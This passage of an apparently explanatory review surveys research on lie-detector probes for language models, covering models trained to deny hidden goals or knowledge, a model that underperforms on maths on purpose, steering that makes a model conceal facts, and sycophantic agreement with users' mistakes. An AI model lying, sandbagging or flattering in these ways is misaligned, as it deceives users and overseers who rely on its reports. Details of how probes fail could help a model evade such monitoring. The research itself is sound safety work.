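That labelling makes the second failure hard to interpret. A model that makes a true statement and believes it is not stating a known falsehood, whatever the user expected. A probe that tracked literal truth would rank these cases backwards and score near 0, while one that tracked the user's expectations would score near 1. The probes scored 0.55, which fits neither, so the instruction to play a dishonest person must have disturbed whatever they had been detecting.

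When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the domains together, it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. So a common direction existed, but training on one type of truth had failed to find it. However, they had trained the joint probe on examples of every kind of lie they tested it on, and they warn that it could still miss a new kind.

They could predict which probes would transfer from the angle between the probes' directions, once they measured the angle properly. The activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary along fewer than 100, and the ordinary cosine counts the idle dimensions as much as the active ones. Their version weights each dimension by how much the test data vary along it:

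cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

Here a and b are the two probe directions and Σ is the covariance of the test data. If a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3), their ordinary cosine is −0.8, so they point in largely opposite directions. But if the data have a variance of 100 along the first dimension, 0.01 along the second and no covariance between them, the weighted cosine is 99.91/100.09, or about 0.998, and the two probes will rank almost all the data the same way. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

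Ying and colleagues also removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes. These still worked on their own domain but fell to near chance on the others, so the model has both general and domain-specific truth directions. Chat training appears to shift them. A probe trained on four of the five types (all but the ethical one) scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70-billion-parameter model before chat training and 0.62 afterwards.

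The general direction predicts truth but may not affect the model's output. To test this, the researchers took 1,024 factual questions, paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same kind, and measured how strongly a smaller Llama model preferred the correct one. Adding a domain-specific truth direction to the model's activations usually strengthened that preference slightly, by an average of 0.05 on a logarithmic scale. Adding the general direction weakened it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specific directions, which alone affect the output. But even adding the specific directions changed the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers.

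### What a probe can learn instead of falsity

Researchers usually produce lies by telling a model to lie, so a probe can score well by detecting the instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how well. If half the trials carry an instruction to be honest and half an instruction to deceive, a probe that reads only the instruction agrees with the correct label at a rate of

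½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where each d is the share of trials on which the model lies under that instruction. If the model always obeys, d_honest is 0 and d_deceptive is 1, so the rate is 1 and the probe looks like a perfect lie detector. If the model lies on 10% of the honest trials and 60% of the deceptive ones, the rate drops to 0.75. In a control experiment, probes could still tell the two instructions apart from inserted replies that stated no answer at all, and so contained nothing to lie about.

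A question with two options gives a probe another shortcut, because the true answer is the one the liar didn't give. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe able to read the output and reverse it scored 0.985. The probe dropped to chance when the researchers trained it on trials where the model answered honestly and tested it on trials where the model concealed the answer. Another of their readouts did not drop to chance in the same test.

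von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such shortcuts in eight published probes. They had three models answer factual questions in the role of characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 replies from these characters and from the ordinary assistant. Then they placed the true and false answers after the same character description, so that a probe could no longer use the description to tell them apart. Many of the eight failed.

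To find out why, the researchers built three sets of questions in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In the first, the false answer is the more probable text. In the second, a character privately believes a falsehood, such as 7 × 6 = 13. In the third, truth conflicts with obedience. The model is told to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, so "(13)" is true but breaks the instruction, while "[11]" is false but follows it. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. A simple linear probe passed all three after the researchers trained it on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with an instruction. The earlier probes had failed because of their training examples, so their failures don't show that the models lacked an internal signal of truth.

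### A lie and an honest denial in the same words

If a lie and an honest statement use the same words, a probe cannot tell them apart by wording. Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, includes a set of this kind among its 72,863 replies from four open models. The model receives a multiple-choice question about hazardous knowledge and must state only whether it knows the answer. Separate tests have shown which questions it can answer. The reply "I do not know the answer" is a lie after those questions and honest after the rest.

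Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Geometry of Lies* that the benchmark's standard probe for Llama-3.3-70B, which reads layer 20, scored an AUROC of 0.12 on these knowledge denials, meaning its ranking was inverted. A probe they trained the same way at layer 40, the middle of the model, scored 0.936.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because a detector that flags any denial of knowledge would reach an AUROC of about 0.92 without access to the activations. It would catch 125 of the 139 lies (90%) and wrongly flag 135 of the 2,000 honest answers (7%), which gives an AUROC of (1 + 0.90 − 0.07)/2. The layer-40 probe also caught none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of replies to ordinary instructions.

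Al Zami and colleagues therefore built a detector that doesn't need any examples of lies. Claude Opus wrote 60 general questions that a large model can certainly answer and 60 questions about private and unrecorded details of real places, which nobody can answer. The researchers put each question into the benchmark's format and inserted the reply themselves, using the same two wordings of "I do not know the answer" every time. They averaged the activations over the reply separately for each group, then subtracted the average for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. They call the result a knowledge direction. Both groups contain the same replies, so the words of the reply cannot produce the difference.

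They then tested the direction on real lies and honest denials matched in wording. For comparison, they scored 1,000 random directions on the same replies, because with so few cases a random direction can do well by luck.

| Model | Knowledge direction (AUROC) | Score that 97.5% of random directions fall below |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 0.840 | 0.755 |
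| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The direction clearly beats chance on Llama and Mistral, barely beats it on Qwen, and fails on Gemma. The reason is unclear. Gemma's test contained only 34 lies, too few for a firm conclusion, and those replies shared only their opening sentence. But a small sample does not easily explain Gemma's result on a wider set of denials, where the direction scored 0.378, well below chance. The researchers chose the middle layer in advance for every model, and the information may be in a different layer in some of them.

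Even where the direction works, it marks whether the model can answer the question, which isn't quite the same as marking whether its output is false. It would presumably give the same reading whether the model then answered, refused or lied. A person can combine that reading with the text of the denial to work out that the denial is false, but this doesn't show that the model does so. The lies and the honest denials also follow different questions, so the direction may partly reflect what the questions are about. A text classifier could tell the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time, and 86% of the time in a better-matched set that gave nearly the same direction.

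Another test avoids some of these problems. Liars' Bench includes a version of Llama further trained to know the user's gender and deny knowing it. A knowledge direction built inside that version separated its lies from its honest denials with an AUROC of 0.861. The score was only 0.629 when the original Llama processed the same transcripts, and since the text was identical, the gap must come from the training. But the best random directions reached 0.824, and the same kind of test failed on Mistral, with an AUROC of 0.440.

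### Models trained to lie

The gender test assumes that training gave the model a belief to conceal. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of models trained to behave deceptively and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they denied. A model that has learned to call the sky green may believe it, or may produce the words as a reflex, and in either case a lie detector should find nothing.

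Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models from two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before answering. Some of these models assume that the user is a woman and deny knowing her gender. When asked about it, they mention in their reasoning that the user is female and that they should deny knowing this, and then they deny it. The researchers kept only lies whose reasoning showed the belief. They also checked whether the belief affected unrelated tasks. For example, when translating "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, the model writes "je suis allée", the feminine form. On new tasks of this kind, the gender models acted on the supposed belief in 60% of cases when trained from the older Qwen and 78% when trained from the newer one. Models trained to do badly at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

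The researchers then compared three detectors on these models and on ordinary models that had only been prompted to lie. The Apollo probe follows a 2025 design by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and is trained on facts stated under honest and deceptive instructions. For the Did-You-Lie probe, the researchers ask the model whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the activations at its yes or no. The third detector uses no activations, only the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it lets through, so guessing gives 0.5.

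| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three fell sharply, though the Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 was still well above chance. Much of its drop in balanced accuracy came from a threshold for flagging lies that no longer suited the model. Thresholds had also distorted earlier results. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers, but the figure fell to 73.2% when Cooney and colleagues corrected a calibration error in the released code.

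An AI judge that read the models' reasoning did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had selected lies whose reasoning revealed what the model believed, which favours a detector that reads reasoning.

A few months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested new probes on seven of the same models, plus one of their own, and got much better results. In their most striking test, two models deny having the same hidden goal, but only one of them has it. With the reasoning removed, the two models' transcripts have the same form. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, flagging 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

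In principle, a probe could separate two models by a training difference unrelated to lying. This probe was trained on other material, so such a difference would match what it had learned to detect as falsehood only by coincidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared each model's denials of the goal it has with its denials of goals it lacks, which varies the question while keeping the model the same. The median AUROC across the eight models was 0.91, with a range from 0.63 to 0.997.

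So why did Cooney and colleagues find so little in the same models? Hollinsworth and colleagues made a closer comparison on the seven shared models, leaving the reasoning in place and using honest answers to control questions. Their probe's median was then 0.94, against 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The methods differ in several ways:

- The Did-You-Lie probe learned from a model's true and false answers about which country a city is in. The newer probe learned from 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, most of them contradicting something stated earlier in the conversation.
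- The older probe reads one layer at one token. The newer one is a small transformer that combines six layers and every token of the final exchange.
- Cooney and colleagues averaged over both generations of Qwen, whereas Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the newer one, which had also shown its secret belief more often in the translation-style tests.
- The two teams also asked different questions and used different honest answers for comparison.

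When Hollinsworth and colleagues used single-layer linear probes trained on their own data, the median AUROC fell to 0.86 at the best layer and 0.74 at the worst. The probe architecture thus accounts for 0.09 of the 0.19 gap at the best layer and all of it at the worst. Nobody has separated the remaining causes. With the reasoning removed, the better probe caught a median of only 40% of the lies at a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials. Asking the model whether it had responded truthfully, and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", gave almost the same median AUROC as the probe.

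The score of 0.63 is for the model that deliberately does badly at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that this model doesn't always believe it has the goal it denies. When they put an example of its bad maths earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. This fits their explanation, but it also changes the test, because the transcript now contains evidence against the denial. The explanation also risks being circular, because if every missed lie can count as a case where the model lacked the relevant belief, no result could show that the probe had failed.

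### False answers without a decision to lie

A false answer can also come from the procedure that picks the words. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program in which one coin toss determines whether it will trade on inside information and another determines whether it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it outputs that it will trade and won't admit it. That output looks deceitful, but it results from chance rather than from any aim to mislead.

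Something similar happens in language models, because a program usually picks each token partly at random. Shkolnikov showed two models an equipment log with seven warnings and asked whether it recorded more than five. Even when a model strongly favoured "yes", the program could still pick "no". The sampling settings left the false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases about one reply in five was false.

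A run that will output "yes" and one that will output "no" have identical activations until the program picks the answer token. They diverge only when the model processes that token. A probe that reads the finished sentence might therefore correctly find that the model represents it as false, even though nothing in the model had favoured the falsehood. To tell such a slip from a lie, researchers need to know which answer the model favoured before the program picked the token.

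Later reports about an earlier state can mislead as well. Shkolnikov told a model to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so the model was in the same state each time, and any choice it had made would have been the same in every run. But when asked afterwards what it had chosen, the model gave answers spread over all ten options. When the prompt named a secret choice, the model put about 99.9% of its probability on that choice. So models can remember a secret choice, but they can also make one up when asked.

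The same caution applies to detectors that ask "Did you lie?" and read what follows. The question changes the model's state, and the model may then judge its earlier answer for the first time. A strong signal at that point means that the model can recognise the falsehood when asked, but it may not have registered it while writing. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not rely on such a question in their comparison with the Did-You-Lie probe, but they left in the reasoning, in which the model often states the secret.

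Shkolnikov did find that the prospect of misleading someone can influence a model. In a simulated trading firm, a model had to report whether it had received inside information. When the manager who would read the report didn't already know, the preference for hiding this was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. The effect depended heavily on how he phrased the question. For Gemma, it was 59 points with positively phrased questions and 8 with negatively phrased ones. He measured preferences between answers, so the result is evidence about why a model conceals something, but it doesn't show how its activations represent the truth.

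### Whose belief does a lie contradict?

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a language model to an author who can simulate many characters, including the assistant that users talk to. A character in a novel can sincerely say she has no idea who committed a murder, even though the novelist knows. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are comfortable attributing beliefs to the character but more hesitant about attributing them to the model.

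This raises a problem for every experiment on denials, because a model could hide what it knows by playing an assistant who doesn't know it. The user would be deceived even though "no persona is ever lying", a phrase Al Zami and colleagues quote. If the model represents the denial from the character's point of view, it might not mark it as false.

Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what neutral elicitation shows the default assistant to believe, whichever character the model is playing. They chose this definition because the user receives the same false information either way. This definition doesn't establish what the model represents while it plays the character.

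The model that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained themselves offers some evidence on that. When its instructions say the user is an enterprise customer, it steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional supplier and denies doing so. When they say the user is on the free tier, it has no such goal. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers, but only 2% of the denials to free-tier users who asked about the same goal. The researchers suggest that the free-tier character believes it has no hidden goal. The signal therefore seems to follow the character the model is playing, as we would expect if the objection is right.

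The model may still hold information about the truth. Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe separated true from false answers even when the model was playing a conspiracy theorist. On Llama and Mistral, the knowledge direction still distinguished the questions the model could answer when it denied knowing. So a model in an ignorant role might contain the answer, in a form that a probe can read, without representing its denial as false. The denial would deceive the user but would not be a known falsehood, so a detector of falsity signals would be right not to flag it.

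### What a claimed signature has to pass

These experiments suggest four checks. The lie and the honest statement should use identical words, or the probe may be detecting phrases such as "I do not know". Researchers should verify the model's belief without relying on the probe, and in the situation where the lie occurs. The probe should also work on topics and kinds of lie absent from its training, which would rule out many of the shortcuts that von Klinski and colleagues found. Finally, changing the supposed signal inside the model should change the model's output, which tests Herrmann and Levinstein's condition that the model uses the signal.

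The denial test by Hollinsworth and colleagues does well on the first three checks because the two models give the same denial, the lying model's reasoning reveals its goal, and the probe was trained mostly on other kinds of falsehood. This test is the best evidence so far that a lie can have an internal signature. The knowledge direction is weaker evidence because it passes the wording check on only some models and may not mark falsity.

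The causal check has produced the least evidence. Ying and colleagues found small effects, and Al Zami and colleagues tried to make Llama more deceptive in 27 role-play scenarios where it had a reason to hide an unfavourable fact. They added a direction that contrasts the activations of deceptive and honest characters, which lowered the rate at which the model disclosed the fact from 0.48 to 0.20. Two random directions had no such effect. But the model also took on the deceptive characters' manner of speaking, so the direction may have changed the role it was playing without changing its representation of the truth. Adding the direction of an ordinary lie probe lowered the disclosure rate by only 0.09, which could have been chance.

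## Does a model that agrees with a user's mistake register the mistake?

A user says that the capital of Australia is Sydney and asks whether that's right, and the model says yes. The model may not have registered the error, or it may have registered the error and agreed anyway. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, calls these accounts "blind agreement" and "registered-but-overridden", and argues for the second. If that is right, models represent their sycophantic answers about facts as false, and it is puzzling that Ying and colleagues' truth probes scored barely above chance on them. Another possibility is that the user's claim changed which answer the model represents as true.

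### Heads that respond to a wrong claim

Pandey studied twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from Google, Alibaba, Meta, Mistral AI and Microsoft, and compared their attention heads. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds its own vector to the current token's activations. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has 208 heads, and the largest models in the study have 5,120.

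To find the heads involved in sycophancy, Pandey gave the models trivia questions in the form "I believe the answer to [question] is [answer]. Am I correct?", with either the right answer or a wrong one. For factual falsehood, the models had to say whether isolated statements were true or false. These statements came from different trivia questions, so shared topics could not produce a match. For each task, Pandey averaged a head's output at the last token of the prompt over the wrong cases and over the right cases, and measured the length of the difference:

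importance of head h = ‖ōₕ(wrong) − ōₕ(right)‖

This gives one ranking of the heads per task. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads appeared in both rankings, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the median overlap among the top heads was 67%, ranging from 40% in Microsoft's Phi-4 to 87% in Gemma-2-2B. The overlap depends on whether the tasks require judging correctness. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with another that required this judgement, Gemma's overlap stayed at 13 heads. It fell to five when the replacement task did not require it.

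Pandey then set the outputs of the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero. The model's rate of agreement with users' wrong claims rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference, not knowledge. The heads do seem to make Gemma less likely to agree with a user's mistake. But if the model can judge isolated statements equally well without them, they cannot be its only means of detecting falsehood.

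Results differed in other models. Silencing the shared heads in Qwen3-8B lowered sycophancy from 100% to 39%. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages had no more effect than doing the same to random heads, perhaps because large models have backup circuits. Removing the whole direction that separates wrong claims from right ones had clearer effects, raising agreement with wrong claims from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B and by 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B.

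The shared heads also remain after training that reduces sycophancy. Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer chat training. Agreement with wrong claims fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one, but the overlap only fell from 57 of the top 72 heads to 51. Pandey also trained two smaller models to prefer replies that correct a mistaken user. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in a version of Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B, but a probe trained on users' right and wrong claims recognised false statements almost as well as before.

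Pandey infers that training masks the circuit without removing it. But a model has to detect users' errors to correct them, so an error detector should survive successful training too. Its survival doesn't show that the old tendency to agree remains.

### The user's claim and the model's reply

Pandey read the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. A wrong claim makes the model more likely to answer "no" in one task and "false" in the other, so the shared heads may be preparing a rejection. When Pandey converted the shared direction into words in Gemma, one end favoured "neither" and "none" and the other favoured "yup" and "agreed".

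The averages also include prompts on which the model went on to correct the user. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with only 3.5% of wrong claims, so its averages are weak evidence of what happens when it gives in. Qwen3-8B's results are more informative, because it agreed with every wrong claim in the test set. A probe trained on its activations after users' right and wrong claims still separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.85. This is the best evidence in the study that a model can register an error and agree anyway. But Qwen3-8B scored only 50%, which is chance level, when asked whether isolated statements were true, so it may just have a strong bias towards "yes".

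Even if the signal does mean that the user's claim is false, the model's agreement is a known falsehood only if the model represents *its own* assertion as false. Answering "yes" endorses the user's claim, so one representation could serve for both, as long as it is still present when the model writes "yes". By then, the model might have lost it or begun to play an assistant who shares the user's view.

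An experiment could close this gap by varying the claim and the reply separately. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, sort replies in this way, using examples such as a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5. A signal for the user's error and a signal for the model's own falsehood would then give different readings:

| User's answer to 18 − 12 | Model's answer | Reading if the signal tracks the user's claim | Reading if the signal tracks the model's reply |
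|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | False | False |
| 5 | 6 | False | True |
| 6 | 6 | True | True |
| 6 | 5 | True | False |

Researchers would have to apply the four checks for any claimed signature and read the model's activations during the reply. They would also need replies that the model wrote itself, because a scripted "yes" may not put it in the same state.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes a dataset that comes close to testing this. It contains 71,708 pairs in which the assistant gives exactly the same agreeing reply to a true or false claim from a user, and it includes only facts that a model judges correctly. Because the assistant always agrees, its reply is false whenever the user's claim is false, so a probe could succeed by tracking the falsity of either one.

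In the data from *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), a professor states a belief and asks what the assistant believes, and the probe reads only the assistant's reply. The honest examples include both corrections and genuine agreements. The data lack the case in the last row of the table, in which the model wrongly contradicts a user who is right. Without that case, a probe can score well by detecting that the model gave in to a mistaken user, whether or not the model represents its reply as false.

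### The same heads can write in different directions

Ordinary truth probes can fail even though the heads are shared, because Pandey's ranking ignores direction. Suppose the difference in a head's output between wrong and right cases is (3, 4) for isolated statements and (−4, 3) for users' claims. Both vectors have length 5, so the head is equally important in both rankings. But the vectors are at right angles, so a probe that reads this head along the first direction can't separate users' wrong claims from their right ones.

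On average, real heads fall between this case and perfect alignment. Pandey measured the cosine between the two differences, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average over the 20 most important heads ranged from 0.43 in Qwen3-8B to 0.81 in Gemma-2-2B. In several models, the two differences pointed in roughly opposite directions for a few heads.

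The two teams also compared different things. Pandey labeled examples by whether the *user* was wrong, regardless of how the model answered, whereas Ying and colleagues tested answers that the model had switched under pressure. A similar difference probably explains the results of Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. After Gemma-3-4B or Llama-3.2-3B answered a question correctly, they replied "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They then trained probes to distinguish conversations in which the model abandoned its answer from those in which it kept it.

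The resulting sycophancy directions had little in common with a truthfulness direction from earlier work. About a third of the top attention heads were the same, and their average cosine similarity was −0.22. Adding the truthfulness direction to Gemma's activations made its answers more accurate but did not reduce how often it backed down. Pushing activations away from the sycophancy direction cut the rate of backing down from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama.

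Pandey attributes the low overlap to differences in prompt format. But the user is wrong in every conversation that Genadi and colleagues compare, so their probe cannot use the user's error to tell the two groups apart. It has to detect whether the model is giving in, while Pandey's detects whether the user has made an error. Genadi and colleagues' probe may also be responding to the apology, since the heads attend strongly to the user's doubt and to phrases such as "You are absolutely right".

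### Does the model find the right answer first?

If a model registers a user's mistake and agrees anyway, we might expect it to compute the right answer and then discard it. Danny Halawi and colleagues found this pattern in a different setting, where a model was given examples with false labels. Its middle layers favoured the correct answer, and then attention heads in late layers copied the wrong label.

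Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, studied sycophancy with the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into answer scores as if that layer were the last. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, the seven models tested chose it 63.7% of the time on average. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, neither the correct answer nor the user's stood out. Between layers 16 and 19, the scores came to favour the correct answer if the user had given no opinion, and the user's answer if they had. The correct answer never gained a strong lead in the runs with an opinion, so the late layers had little to override, despite the paper's title.

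Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, show how this could happen. They copied the last token's activations, one layer at a time, from a run without the user's opinion into a run with it. In Llama-3.1-8B, this began to restore the correct answer from about layer 12, although the model doesn't retrieve an answer until layer 17. So the opinion arrives before retrieval and changes which answer the model retrieves. A few early attention heads carry the opinion, and disabling them removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy. Later heads that normally retrieve the correct answer retrieved the user's answer instead.

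This looks more like redirection than override, but it doesn't establish blind agreement. These tests track the answer the model is preparing, so they could miss a judgement that the user is wrong if it is elsewhere in the activations and doesn't favour any particular answer. Chen and colleagues themselves suggest that Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness rather than the opinion.

When the user only asks "Are you sure?", a largely different set of attention heads is involved. Several of them encode the correct answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it, which is closer to an override. However, the model's first reply already contains the correct answer, so a head could encode that answer without marking it as correct.

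Pandey reports signs of a late override in Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B but not in Llama-3.1-70B. In the two smaller models, the logit-lens gap between runs that resisted the user and runs that agreed was largest before the final layer. But this gap is a difference between two averages, so it doesn't show that the model ever favoured the correct answer in the runs where it agreed.

### Agreement on opinions

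If a user says that pineapple belongs on pizza and the model agrees, there is no fact for it to get wrong. The model may still be flattering the user, but its answer contains no falsehood to register, except perhaps a false report of its own view. Pandey found that agreement on opinions involved many of the same attention heads as agreement on facts, but that the direction for opinion agreement was nearly at right angles to the one for factual correctness. Silencing the shared heads had small effects on opinion agreement, with opposite signs in different models.

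Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied conversations in which the model first corrected a false claim or stayed neutral on an opinion, and then the user pushed back. They trained one probe to detect when the model gave in on facts and another to detect when it gave in on opinions. They found that the relation between the internal representations of these two kinds of sycophancy depends on the model.

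| Model | Facts probe, tested on opinions (AUROC) | Opinions probe, tested on facts (AUROC) | Cosine between the two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.70 | −0.11 |

The Gemma probe, which was trained only on opinions, detected most cases where the model gave in to the user on facts. It cannot have learned to detect factual falsehood from opinions, so it presumably detects capitulation. A high score from a sycophancy probe is therefore not evidence that the model represents its answer as false.

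Similar replies may also come from several different internal states. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed modes of sycophancy. A classifier given only the text distinguished them with 57.8% accuracy, but they were perfectly separable in the activations from layer 14 onwards. Some of that separation could come from differences between the situations that prompted the replies.

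### When the user changes the model's mind

Suppose the pharmacist's model has no report to consult. When asked repeatedly how many patients the trial had, it gives 300 in 55% of runs and 400 in 45%, and its confidence in each number matches these rates. The pharmacist then says there were 400. If she is four times as likely to say 400 when the number is 400 as when it is 300, the odds on 400 become 45/55 × 4, or about 3.3 to 1. The model should now assign 400 a probability of about 77%, so it can sincerely agree with her.

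Neutral elicitation would mislabel "400" as a known falsehood, because the model usually says 300 when the pharmacist's remark is removed. If the model had initially given 300 a 99% probability, the same remark would have raised the probability of 400 to only about 4%, and the model's agreement would be much more suspicious.

Models do yield more when they are unsure. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models the same questions 50 or 100 times and measured how much the answers varied, using their entropy:

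H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of runs that gave answer a. H is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it splits evenly between two. The researchers then proposed a new, wrong option. On economics questions, Llama-3.3-70B switched to it in 7% of cases when H was 0 and in 77% when H was above 0. On business questions, GPT-5.4 switched in 14% of cases when H was 0 and in 30% when H was above 0.

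Guo and colleagues call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy". That label may be too strong, because a model can give the same answer every time without being certain, and good evidence can change a confident speaker's mind. Some models also yielded more at zero entropy when the prompt attributed the suggestion to a physician or a panel of economists.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that in much factual sycophancy, a model is updating on new information as it ordinarily does, but giving too much weight to what the user says. They gave four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, false claims from different sources. The models changed their answers far more often when a claim came from a textbook or an expert than when it came from the user, and they yielded more as a source's stated accuracy rose. When the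 user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. The models also yielded to users about as often when told that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer.

The grader test doesn't rule out flattery. A model that learned in training to defer to users may do so even when the user isn't watching, and the instructions in both versions said that only correctness counted. In a different set-up, *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reports that five of six models conformed more when they faced an evaluation. The smaller models that Wang and colleagues tested agreed with users who claimed to be experts about as often as with users who claimed to be beginners, which is hard to explain if those models were weighing the user's reliability.

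Shapira and colleagues also found that sycophancy and updating depend on some of the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. In each of two smaller models, they used examples of sycophancy to select 1,000 weights and set them to zero. This made the models less sycophantic, but also less willing to accept correct information from reliable sources. When they selected weights using only updates from reliable sources, about a third were the same as in the original selection. When they used new examples of sycophancy, 70 to 85% were the same.

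Asking for the opposite answer doesn't settle what a model believes either. *BrokenMath* (2025) tests how models respond when users ask them to prove false theorems, and it acknowledges that a model might sincerely believe the theorem. To check for this, the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to prove the negation of each theorem, and it tried 97.7% of the time. They took this as clear evidence of sycophancy, but a model that treated each request as evidence that the statement was provable would behave the same way.

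A better check would leave the user's claim in the conversation and test the model's belief indirectly. For example, after the model agrees that there were 400 patients, a researcher could ask it what share of them had nausea. If it divides by 300, it has kept its earlier estimate and its agreement was probably insincere. If it divides by 400, its belief may have changed, though it could also be using a number it still believes is wrong. If some users in Ying and colleagues' test did persuade the model, the truth probes were correct in not detecting a falsehood in those cases.

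## Does a model know when it invents a fact?

Suppose the pharmacist has no report to consult and asks a model who led an older drug trial. The model answers "R. Halvorsen", but nobody of that name exists. The model may have learned the right name in training and still written a wrong one. Or it may never have learned the name, in which case it may or may not have represented internally that it lacked the name.

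The answer "Halvorsen" looks the same in each case, but the model can know it is false only if it learned the right name, because otherwise it has nothing that contradicts the answer. (The forger doesn't need the right name, since he knows he invented his.) Even a model that learned the right name may not be using it. The name stays in the weights either way, but a falsity signal has to appear in the activations as the model writes. If a model without the right name registers that the name is missing, it has an uncertainty signal. If it registers nothing, its activations will look like those behind any sincere statement.

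### How a model recognises a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the point at which a model registers that it has no facts about someone. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each direction d is called a feature, the number a in front of it measures how active the feature is, and b is a fixed offset. For any one text, most of the a's are zero. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it.

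The team asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They scored each feature by the difference in how often it was active at the end of known and unknown names, so a feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of entity, so a feature that separated known from unknown names only for basketball players ranked low.

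The middle layers contained the best features. One was active on real names such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another on made-up names such as "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the player Wilson Brown.

These features also affect what the model does. The chat version of the smaller Gemma sometimes declines to answer questions about unknown entities. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name feature to its activations, it declined almost every time, even when asked about a famous player. When they removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. Adding the known-name feature had a smaller average effect, but it could make the model invent an answer, as it did for a question about Wilson Brown that the unmodified model had declined. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in a Llama model. The researchers had to add vectors about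 twice as long as the activations, so these experiments may exaggerate what the features do in normal use.

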